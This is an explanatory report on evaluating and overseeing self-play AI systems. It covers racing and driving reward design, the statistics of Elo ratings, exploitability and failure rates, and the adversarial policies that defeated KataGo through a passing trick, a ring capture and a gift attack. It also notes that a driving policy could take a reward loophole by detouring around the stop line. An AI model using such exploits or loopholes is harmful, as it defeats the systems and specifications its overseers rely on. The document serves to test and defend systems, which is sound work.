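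The researchers first tried to assign blame automatically and penalise the program only when it was at fault. As they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies to be more aggressive. For the final races, the researchers chose a cruder rule that penalised the program for every collision, whoever caused it. They also added a penalty for running into the car in front, which increased with the difference in speed.

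This was still not enough for the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the 24 Hours of Le Mans. Raising the penalty for all collisions made the program drive too cautiously, so the researchers added an "unsporting collision" penalty, which applied when the program hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight. It also covered any collision in a bend, unless an opponent had hit the program from behind.

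When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties, the program became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged these versions much too unsportsmanlike. The penalties worked, but the program's conduct also depended on its training opponents. It became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's own, slower computer drivers, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent. An overseer who compared only the reward with the specification would have missed this, because the choice of training opponents does not appear in the reward.

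People made the final decision on which policy would race. Automatic tests first measured the speed, collisions and specific skills of thousands of saved versions. A committee then looked at rankings, plots and videos to find versions that seemed both competitive and well behaved. The finalists raced against test drivers, whose opinions counted towards the decision. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team used a separate policy that the test drivers found acceptable, and switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

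Four copies of Sophy raced a team of four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. The human team won the first event in July 2021 by 86 points to 70, and Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. In the rematch's race at Sarthe, the Sophy team received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. Sophy's team behaved roughly like a hard-racing human team, although one race with so few incidents cannot establish much more. The penalties are still useful evidence about conduct because the stewards judged what happened on the track and did not rely on the program's own penalty score.

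### Adding the limits to the reward

A developer might reply that none of this requires a separate document, because they can add any limits that matter to the reward and train the system on it. The collision penalties in Sophy show that this can work, and the loophole in Tartu looks easy to close. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, so that a detour through the oncoming lane would no longer help.

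Even this simple repair requires the developers to decide whether the new penalty applies to a car that entered the junction on green and is still there when the light changes. If it does, they will copy the feature of CARLA's rule that probably produced most of the 110 violations. If it does not, the simulator must track when each car entered, including cars that came in through the wrong lane.

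A policy will break a rule when the gain is larger than the penalty in its reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running a red light saves time worth 0.30 in later reward. If the penalty for touching the stop line is 0.20, the car gains 0.10 by driving straight through. Raising the penalty to 0.50 makes the car wait, but only if it cannot drive around the line. If a detour around the line loses 0.05 under the other reward terms, the car gains 0.25 by taking it, whether the penalty is 0.20, 0.50 or 10. A developer therefore cannot fix a faulty definition of the violation by increasing the penalty's weight.

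The Tartu study provides evidence about the effect of penalty size, because each simulated driver had a randomly chosen collision penalty. Drivers with very low penalties were involved in far more than their share of crashes. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a penalty weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only about a fifth of all pairs would include such a vehicle. The penalty for leaving the road had a clear effect only at low weights. Above 0.25, drivers avoided the edge equally well.

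Adding new terms to a reward can create new loopholes. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for passing because, with the progress reward alone, the program learned to sit safely behind a fast opponent. The passing reward could have led it to drop back and overtake the same car repeatedly, so they made it lose as much for falling behind as it gained for moving ahead. The program could also gain by cutting corners, so they turned the reward off in the two hardest sections of Sarthe. Some penalties grew with the square of the speed and became so large that they made training unstable, which required another correction.

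Each change also requires more training and testing, because a policy that has learned to avoid one kind of collision may have become worse at something else. Sophy's racing policies took between 7 and 12 days to train on about 20 PlayStations. The researchers tuned the weights by hand and used different ones for each of the three tracks, so a reward that produces acceptable conduct on one track does not guarantee it on another.

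Some limits are difficult to add because nobody can define them well enough for a computer to check. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to determine whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. A car might slow down to give way, to prepare for a turn, or because the car in front has slowed. For such cases they suggest combining self-play with human driving data, since a policy can imitate conduct that nobody has defined. Someone still has to judge whether the policy has learned to yield, much as the stewards did for Sophy, and that person needs to know what counts as yielding under the specification.

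## Measuring how well the system meets its goal

Once an overseer has a specification, they can start to measure how well a system meets it. A Go program is meant to win, so the natural evidence is its match score. In the best-known example, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, as *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports in its abstract (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017). AlphaGo Zero had trained for only three days, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

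### What a match score establishes

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but it could still have a small chance of losing each game. If the games are independent and it loses each with probability *p*, its probability of winning all 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. With a 2% chance of losing each game, it would still win all 100 about 13% of the time.

Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would make the probability of the observed result less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.0295, so the 95% upper bound on AlphaGo Zero's loss rate is about 3%.

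The upper bound assumes that the games are independent. Two programs that choose their moves in nearly the same way every time may repeat nearly the same game. If the 100 games were in effect 20 different games, each repeated five times, the upper bound would rise to 14%. An overseer should ask for the game records and check how soon the games diverge.

The bound also applies only to games against AlphaGo Lee, with the hardware and time limits of that match. Wins against many different opponents support a broader claim. AlphaGo Master, a version that came between the two, won all 60 of its games against professional players, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on its chance of losing a similar game to a similar professional. The 4–1 score against Lee Sedol is much weaker evidence than either result, because an evenly matched AlphaGo would have had a 19% chance of winning at least four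 of the five games.

### Elo ratings

A win rate describes one pair of players. To compare many players on one scale, chess and Go organisations use ratings, most often the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If A and B have ratings *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ, A's expected score against B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᴮ − Rᴬ)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.50, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Turning the formula round converts a score into a rating gap:

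Rᴬ − Rᴮ = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, which implies an Elo rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 363 points. With only 100 games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 94%, which corresponds to a gap of between 250 and 490 points. DeepMind's published ratings for the two programs, 5,185 and 4,858, differ by 327 points, which is within that range.

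The formula gives no finite answer for the 100–0 match, because E is 1 and the denominator is zero. With the 3% upper bound on the loss rate, the gap is at least about 600 points.

Ratings are useful because they predict the results of unplayed matches. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, the formula predicts that A will score 0.91 against C. This works only if strength is a single quantity.

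### When a lower-rated player wins every time

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which a single measure of strength cannot rank the strategies. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A game is non-transitive when strategies can form a cycle like this, so that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C.

Suppose ten programs play each other at rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. One always chooses rock, one always chooses paper, and eight always choose scissors. The rock program averages 0.89 points per game, each scissors program 0.50, and the paper program 0.11. A rating list would put rock at the top and paper at the bottom, yet paper beats rock in every game. Rock is rated highly because most of the pool plays scissors. A developer who rates a self-play system mainly against its own earlier versions may have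 a similar pool, because those versions are likely to play alike.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles matter less as players get stronger. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents how many strategies at that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well.

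The middle can be enormously wide. Go has been proved to contain a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy has a number, which it announces in code through where it places its early stones. It then reads its opponent's number, looks up in a fixed table which of the two is supposed to win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. No sensible player behaves like this, so the proof leaves open how common cycles are among players who are trying to win.

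The evidence that the top narrows is experimental. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs, including some that tried to lose, by varying how far each searched and which random numbers it used. They played the programs against one another and sorted them into groups whose members balance each other out, as rock, paper and scissors do. The groups were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top. For Go, however, the researchers used a board of only 3×3 points, and even there the strongest group contained more than one strategy. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, recorded on an online platform.

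If the pattern holds generally, ratings are more trustworthy among very strong players than among average ones. But both studies sampled players who were not trying to beat one particular opponent, and such a sample can easily miss a specialist. KataGo is very strong, yet it has lost to programs trained only to beat it.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures what the worst specialist could do. Let *σ* be the system's strategy, and let *u(τ, σ)* be the average payoff to an opponent who plays strategy *τ* against it. If *v* is the opponent's average payoff when both sides play perfectly, then

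exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(τ, σ) − v

The strategy *τ* that reaches this maximum is the best response to *σ*. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is 0, because neither side has an advantage.

Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The table shows how much an opponent gains on average by always making the same choice.

| Opponent always plays | Gain from rock (50%) | Gain from paper (25%) | Gain from scissors (25%) | Total per game |
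|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Always choosing paper is the best response, since no mixture of the three choices can do better than the best single one. The player's exploitability is 0.25, which means it loses about 250 points over 1,000 games against that response. Against a copy of itself, the player breaks even, but so does a player who always chooses rock, whose exploitability is 1. An average score of zero against a copy is therefore no evidence of quality in a symmetric game. The only strategy here with an exploitability of 0 is to choose each option a third of the time.

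Low exploitability is also different from a high win rate. The player who mixes the three options equally only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, even though that opponent is easy to beat.

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a full-strength Go program, because that would require comparing all possible opposing strategies. An overseer can train an opponent against the program and measure how much the opponent wins, but this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

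The exact exploitability would be less informative in Go than in rock-paper-scissors anyway. Suppose a program always plays the same move in the same position. If even one sequence of moves beats it, a best response can repeat that sequence and win every time. The program then has the worst possible exploitability in those games, however hard the sequence is to find. When deciding whether to release the program, how much effort it takes to find a winning strategy matters as much as whether one exists.

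### What self-play guarantees in theory

A pair of strategies is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, so on average it gets at least what perfect play guarantees, even against opponents unlike any in training. If self-play reliably reached an equilibrium, a system trained only against copies of itself would have this guarantee against any opponent.

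In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the other player's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

The guarantee covers the average strategies rather than the latest one. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors trains only to beat its most recent version. It starts with rock, moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so a chart of those results would show excellent progress even though the program is repeating the same three strategies. Averaged over a full cycle, it plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy.

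Practical training breaks most of the conditions in Robinson's proof:

- Fictitious play finds an exact best response at every step. AlphaZero only shifts its weights slightly towards better play.
- Fictitious play responds to the whole history. AlphaZero generates its training games with its latest weights.
- The proof concerns an average of many strategies. Developers normally release a single network.
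- The process may need to run indefinitely. AlphaZero's training games covered a tiny fraction of the possible Go positions, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest.

Czarnecki and colleagues point out that training against just the latest opponent is sure to keep improving a system only in games without cycles. They also used their sampled programs to test training against a group of past strategies. At each step, they replaced the oldest member of the group with the weakest program that beat the group on average. Small groups went round in cycles, but large enough groups reached the strongest strategies in almost all the experiments on real games. There is no simple way to find the group size needed without working through the entire game.

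Tree search and a good starting point can reduce the problem by keeping a program away from the weak strategies where cycles are most common. This may be why fairly simple self-play produced such strong Go programs. An overseer therefore has a reason to expect strong play from such programs, but still needs to search for weaknesses.

The guarantee does not apply to driving, because traffic is neither two-player nor zero-sum. A policy that drives on the right is in equilibrium with copies that do the same, but it would be dangerous in a country where people drive on the left.

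### Counting failures

In driving, the overseer also has to measure how often the system breaks the limits in its specification. This is straightforward when failures are fairly common. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, tested a self-play driving policy on 10,000 traffic scenes that were not used in training, taken from recordings by the driverless-car company Waymo. On average, 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene hit something and 0.31% left the road.

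The percentage of vehicles that collided varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 3.17 points. Dividing this by the square root of the number of scenes, 10,000, gives a standard error of about 0.03 points, so the 95% range for the collision rate is roughly 0.38% to 0.50%. Sampling error is small, so collecting more scenes of the same kind would add little precision.

The 0.44% collision rate is less reassuring when converted to driving time. Each scene lasts at most nine seconds, so the rate amounts to about one collision for every 34 minutes of driving. The interval could be even shorter, because vehicles leave the scene as soon as they reach their goal. An overseer should always ask how much driving a single trial represents.

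### Gigaflow's three million kilometres

Gigaflow, which the Tartu researchers tried to match, has a far better reported record. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained it at Apple on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). In a long test, it averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. For comparison, the paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

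These figures make Gigaflow between 3.6 and 121 times as safe as a human driver. The range is wide because the two human crash rates differ so much, which is a reason to be cautious about the comparison. The San Francisco figure comes from a study of ride-hail drivers in one dense city, and the two sources probably also differ in what they count as a crash.

The conditions of the Gigaflow test differ even more from ordinary driving:

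| | Gigaflow's long test | The US figure |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any collision or departure from the road | Crashes that reach the police |
| Other drivers | 49 copies of the same policy, all set to drive cautiously | Everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers |
| What the driver knows | Positions and speeds supplied by the simulator | What a person can see, in any weather |
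| Vehicle control | No random disturbances | Ice, worn tyres and mechanical faults |
| Roads | Synthetic town maps like those in training | All public roads |

The strict definition of an incident works against Gigaflow, because it counts minor scrapes that human drivers may not report to the police. Nearly everything else in the comparison works in its favour. During testing, the researchers made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on each side to the policy, which encouraged it to leave more room, and let it make 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training. The two distances also cover different kinds of driving. Gigaflow drove three million km in 17.5 years, an average of about 20 km/h, whereas the American figure includes motorways.

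Differences in how incidents are counted may account for another factor of up to two. A collision between two cars is one crash in American statistics, but two incidents when counted per driver. The researchers also do not report how many incidents their average is based on. If there were ten, for example, the true average distance between incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.3 million km.

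The same paper has results from less favourable traffic. In the Waymax simulator, which is built on Waymo's recordings, simple rules control the other vehicles. Gigaflow had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each, or one for every half hour of driving. The researchers reviewed all of them and attributed 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the rule-based vehicles and 78 to scenes that began with a collision already happening. That leaves five that Gigaflow caused and could have avoided, or about one for every 20 hours of driving.

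Neither rate is a forecast for ordinary roads, because the scenes are short and some are faulty. But the result changed by several orders of magnitude when the system drove among other traffic instead of cautious copies of itself, and the size of that change depends heavily on how the developers assigned blame. An overseer should have someone other than the developers review at least a sample of those blame judgements.

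Other self-play drivers show a similar gap. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies at many stages of training and found about ten times as many at-fault collisions in rule-based traffic as among self-play drivers. More training did not steadily reduce the number. According to the paper, Gigaflow's randomised rewards produce more robust drivers but require a lot of computing. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), most policies trained without human data collided somewhat more often in recorded human traffic than in rule-based traffic.

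A failure rate also needs a measure of progress beside it, because a car that stays still rarely causes a crash. On a Waymo benchmark for simulated traffic, 0.80% of the vehicles Gigaflow controlled were in a collision at some point, compared with 0.35% when the researchers kept everyone still. The policies that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu got stuck in 17% of their CARLA scenarios. In some of these, their car and an oncoming one both braked to avoid a crash and then neither moved, which would count as a success if only collisions were measured.

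### How many clean trials are enough

An overseer often wants to know how much testing would support a required failure rate. This reverses the calculation for the 100–0 match. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Supporting a rate below *p* therefore takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure. The exact number is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

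| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The same rule works for distance. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per 829,000 km, a tester needs about 2.5 million km without a crash. If one crash occurs, the tester needs about 3.9 million km.

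The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every run of the test. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test by luck. If its developer can run the test ten times and show only the best result, the chance rises to 40%. Retraining also resets the count, because the earlier trials tested the old policy.

These distances are expensive to drive on real roads but cost almost nothing in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost of Gigaflow's simulated driving at less than $5 per million km, so 2.5 million km would cost about $12. However, the bound holds only when situations occur in the same proportions as in the test, so even a billion kilometres of driving among cautious copies of the policy cannot establish how it will respond to a drunk driver.

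### Why random tests miss rare failures

Even with realistic proportions, nearly all random tests cover situations that the system handles easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving policy fails in 10% of encounters with a cyclist against a low sun, and that 0.1% of trips include such an encounter. It then fails this way on one trip in 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 random trips will probably meet the situation about once, and has a 90% chance of recording no such failures.

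A tester who suspects the problem can devote 500 of the 1,000 trips to it and should see about 50 failures. This makes the situation 500 times as common as it is on the road, so the tester divides the failure rate by 500 to get the real-world rate. Fifty failures in 1,000 trips becomes one in 10,000. The same amount of testing has now found the defect and measured how often it would cause a failure on the road.

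The hard part is finding the situations in which the system fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a study of simulated driving and a simulated humanoid body, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show that random testing can miss catastrophic failures entirely, sometimes even when it uses as much computing as training did. A good policy fails too rarely for its own failures to be very informative, so the researchers trained a predictor on the failures of weaker, related policies, such as versions from earlier in training. They then tested the finished policy mainly in situations the predictor rated as dangerous, and corrected the failure rate for the unequal sampling. This method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

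The method depends on the finished policy failing in some of the same situations as related, weaker policies. If training removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor may direct tests away from the new one. The corrected estimate is still right on average as long as every situation has some chance of being selected, but a single round of tests may easily miss the new weakness and give a failure rate that is far too low.

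| Measure | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Match score | How often does the system beat this opponent under these conditions? | How would it do against a different kind of opponent? |
| Elo rating | How does it compare with the other players in the pool? | Can a lower-rated player beat it reliably? |
| Exploitability | How much could the best possible opponent gain? | How hard would that opponent be to find? |
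| Failure rate in random trials | How often does it break a limit in this mix of situations? | Does the mix match real use? |
| Run of clean trials | How high could the failure rate still be? | Where would the first failure occur? |
| Tests aimed at suspected weak points | How often does it fail there, and how much does that add to the overall rate? | Does it have weaknesses that nobody suspects? |

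## Searching for play that defeats the system

To find weaknesses that nobody suspects, a tester can train a second program solely to beat the system. The tester freezes the system, so that it stops learning, and has the new program play it repeatedly. Since the frozen system always follows the same policy, the new program faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Perfect training would produce the best response to that policy, but real training produces only an approximate best response. Researchers call the new program an adversarial policy, or adversary, and the frozen system the victim.

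Self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that a copy of the program would happen to find, but it can miss others because both sides use the same value estimates. If those estimates are badly wrong for some kind of position, the opponent has no reason to steer the game there. The position then hardly ever comes up in training, and the error goes uncorrected. An adversary starts without those estimates and is rewarded for finding positions where they fail.

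### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a downloaded copy can, but they did not use its weights.

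They trained each adversary with a loop much like AlphaZero's, with three changes:

- When the adversary's tree search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network, not its own, to choose KataGo's replies.
- The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo.
- It started from random weights and first met early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one with more search.

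The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The adversary took one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules that KataGo was trained and set up to use, the area did not count while they were there. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the GPU time used to train KataGo.

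This attack depended on how the game was scored, so a Go player might dismiss it. The researchers closed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a new adversary against the patched version and got an attack unrelated to scoring.

In this second attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

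| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware, so that much search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers estimate is just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

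The adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles matter less as players get stronger, because a player weaker than amateurs regularly beats one stronger than any human champion. Deeper search doesn't explain the adversary's wins, since the adversary did best with 128 to 600 simulations per move and more did not help.

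Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of these programs.

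### From a win rate to a bound on exploitability

An adversary's results give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's average payoff at 4,096 simulations is 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.914. The bound is this payoff minus the value of the game, which is the payoff the adversary would get if both sides played perfectly.

If the adversary plays Black and White equally often, the advantage of one colour cancels the disadvantage of the other, so the value of the game is 0, even though nobody knows which colour wins under perfect play. On that assumption, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.914 out of a maximum of 1. Sampling error could lower the bound to about 0.89.

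The bound depends on this assumption. If the adversary had always played the colour that wins under perfect play, the value would be 1 and the bound would be −0.086. Exploitability is never negative, so the same 95.7% win rate would not show that the system was exploitable. An overseer should therefore ask how the tester assigned colours or, in other games, who moved first.

At ten million simulations, the same calculation gives 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, and the bound could be as low as 0.15. These figures also don't show that extra search halves KataGo's exploitability, because the adversary had never trained against more than 131,072 simulations, and one trained against ten million might do better.

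### A second team and an AlphaZero replica

At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), a team from DeepMind and the University of Alberta, trained adversaries against two other Go programs in *Approximate Exploitability*. Both programs were built by AlphaZero's method but learned their value estimates differently. One program won about 77% of its games against the other, yet the adversary beat this stronger program in roughly 40% of games and the weaker one in only about 20%. A developer who chose between them by match score would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

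The researchers then changed the training schedule so that the adversary first played AlphaZero with a single simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report that the adversary's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the published curves as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 simulations plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

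The two studies support each other because the teams attacked separately trained programs. They show little about systems trained in other ways, since both victims learned the way AlphaZero did and both attacks queried the victim's network while searching.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's creator, David Wu, began to repair the program in December 2022 by starting some of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. These games were 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily. It won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 simulations per move.

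Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network, even though that network was now using 4,096 simulations. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of Wu's repair and two further defences. For one, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The other was a program trained from scratch on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from the convolutional networks in most Go programs. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails on large groups.

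| Victim | Simulations per move | Attack | Win rate | Attack's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | Original ring | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | New ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round ring | 42% | 26% |
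| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Separately trained ring | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Adapted ring | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first row refers to the same attack that Wang and colleagues put at 14%. The figure is lower because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of how much compute KataGo's training took.

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But the adversary has set up the position so that the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for the moves that the rule forbids.

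The nine-round defence came closest to working. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained attack won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. But the defence weakened ordinary play. The unrepaired KataGo of 2022 won 66% of its games against the repaired program. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defence, so more rounds would require a lot of computing.

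The vision transformer plays at about the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 simulations. A ring attack beat it too, which counts against Wu's suggestion. The 467% is high partly because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training and the figure includes everything spent on the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's own training. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself causes the flaw, since playing against an identical opponent may discourage exploration, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

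### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since also adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a customer notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new network's analysis is significantly stronger and that it misreads complicated fights less often. These gains are in ordinary play, and the notice gives no results against ring attacks. The earlier transformer failed against them, so the new one may not be immune.

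In July 2026 KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, by two games to one. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had studied KataGo for months, and some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. He won the last game by 11.5 points with calm, territorial play. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes the second game, in which he cut a large white group in two and won by 4.5 points. KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in the 20 seconds it had for each move.

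Shin won by playing well from a large head start, and neither account describes anything like a ring attack. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently, even with that head start. Pelrine had given KataGo a nine-stone head start and won. The difference gives a rough idea of how much weaker than usual a program can be against an opponent who knows its blind spot.

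Shin also said that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may be partly responsible, because a trap that might work against a human rarely works in training, where the opponent is a copy of KataGo that would see through it.

### Whether the flaw matters without an attacker

One view is that such flaws concern only people with determined opponents, so a club that uses KataGo to review its members' games has little to fear. Many enthusiasts and professionals have practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. Rings of this kind must therefore be rare, or rarely decisive, when both players are simply trying to play well. Timbers and colleagues accept that worst cases may matter less in practice when outsiders have too little access to a system to probe it.

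The opposing view is that KataGo's results never showed that it understood when a group of stones is safe. One argument for this view is that the mistake is easy to avoid. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over from it and, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately do substantially better. KataGo fails even the weakest version of this test, because an amateur who took over in time would capture the small group inside the ring and end the attack.

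The failed repairs are stronger evidence. KataGo practised on many ring positions and learned to handle those rings, but it could be beaten again by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. These changes make almost no difference to a human defender. A player who understood why the first ring was in danger would not need to practise against each new shape separately.

A reader of *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the repair study, offered a narrower explanation for some of the attacks. The reader suggested that they delay the disaster by so many moves that the network can't detect it without search. This fits the gift attack and the separately trained ring attack, which both become much less effective when KataGo searches further. It fits the original ring attack much less well, because that attack still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million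 simulations per move.

The second view is right about what a match record can support. The games KataGo won hardly ever contained these positions, so its wins weren't evidence of how it would play them. A program can misjudge rings and still judge most other positions better than any human, so it would go too far to conclude that KataGo understands nothing. The first view is right about ordinary use, but only while the attack remains unknown. Finding the ring attack took thousands of GPU-days, but after the researchers published the games, anyone with enough skill could learn it by studying them.

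This also limits the argument that a strong player's strange moves are probably good. In a ring position, an amateur who thinks KataGo has blundered may well be right, and KataGo's 99% estimate is no reason for the amateur to change their mind.

### Setting a search budget

An overseer should first consider who might attack the system and how much computing power they could use. The tester needs at least that much, and should have better access than an outsider would, including earlier versions of the system and unrestricted queries to its network. The tester also needs a target that matches the specification. In Go, winning is a sufficient target. When the system drives a car, an opponent rewarded for any collision would learn to ram the car, so the opponent should be rewarded only for collisions that the car could have avoided.

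The search budget is conveniently measured as a share of the computing used to train the system. In the KataGo studies, a search limited to 1% would have been enough for the passing trick but not for the finished ring attack, and most of the successful attacks took between 5% and 26%. These figures come from one game and one family of programs, so they are a rough starting point and don't show how much searching is enough for other systems.

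How the tester divides the budget matters too. Suppose a system took 10,000 GPU-days to train and the overseer sets aside 15% of that, or 1,500 GPU-days. The tester might divide them like this:

| Use | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Cheap searches that need no training, and trials of the method on known flaws | 100 |
| Six separate adversaries, 150 each | 900 |
| Further training of the most promising one, and a new search after any repair | 500 |

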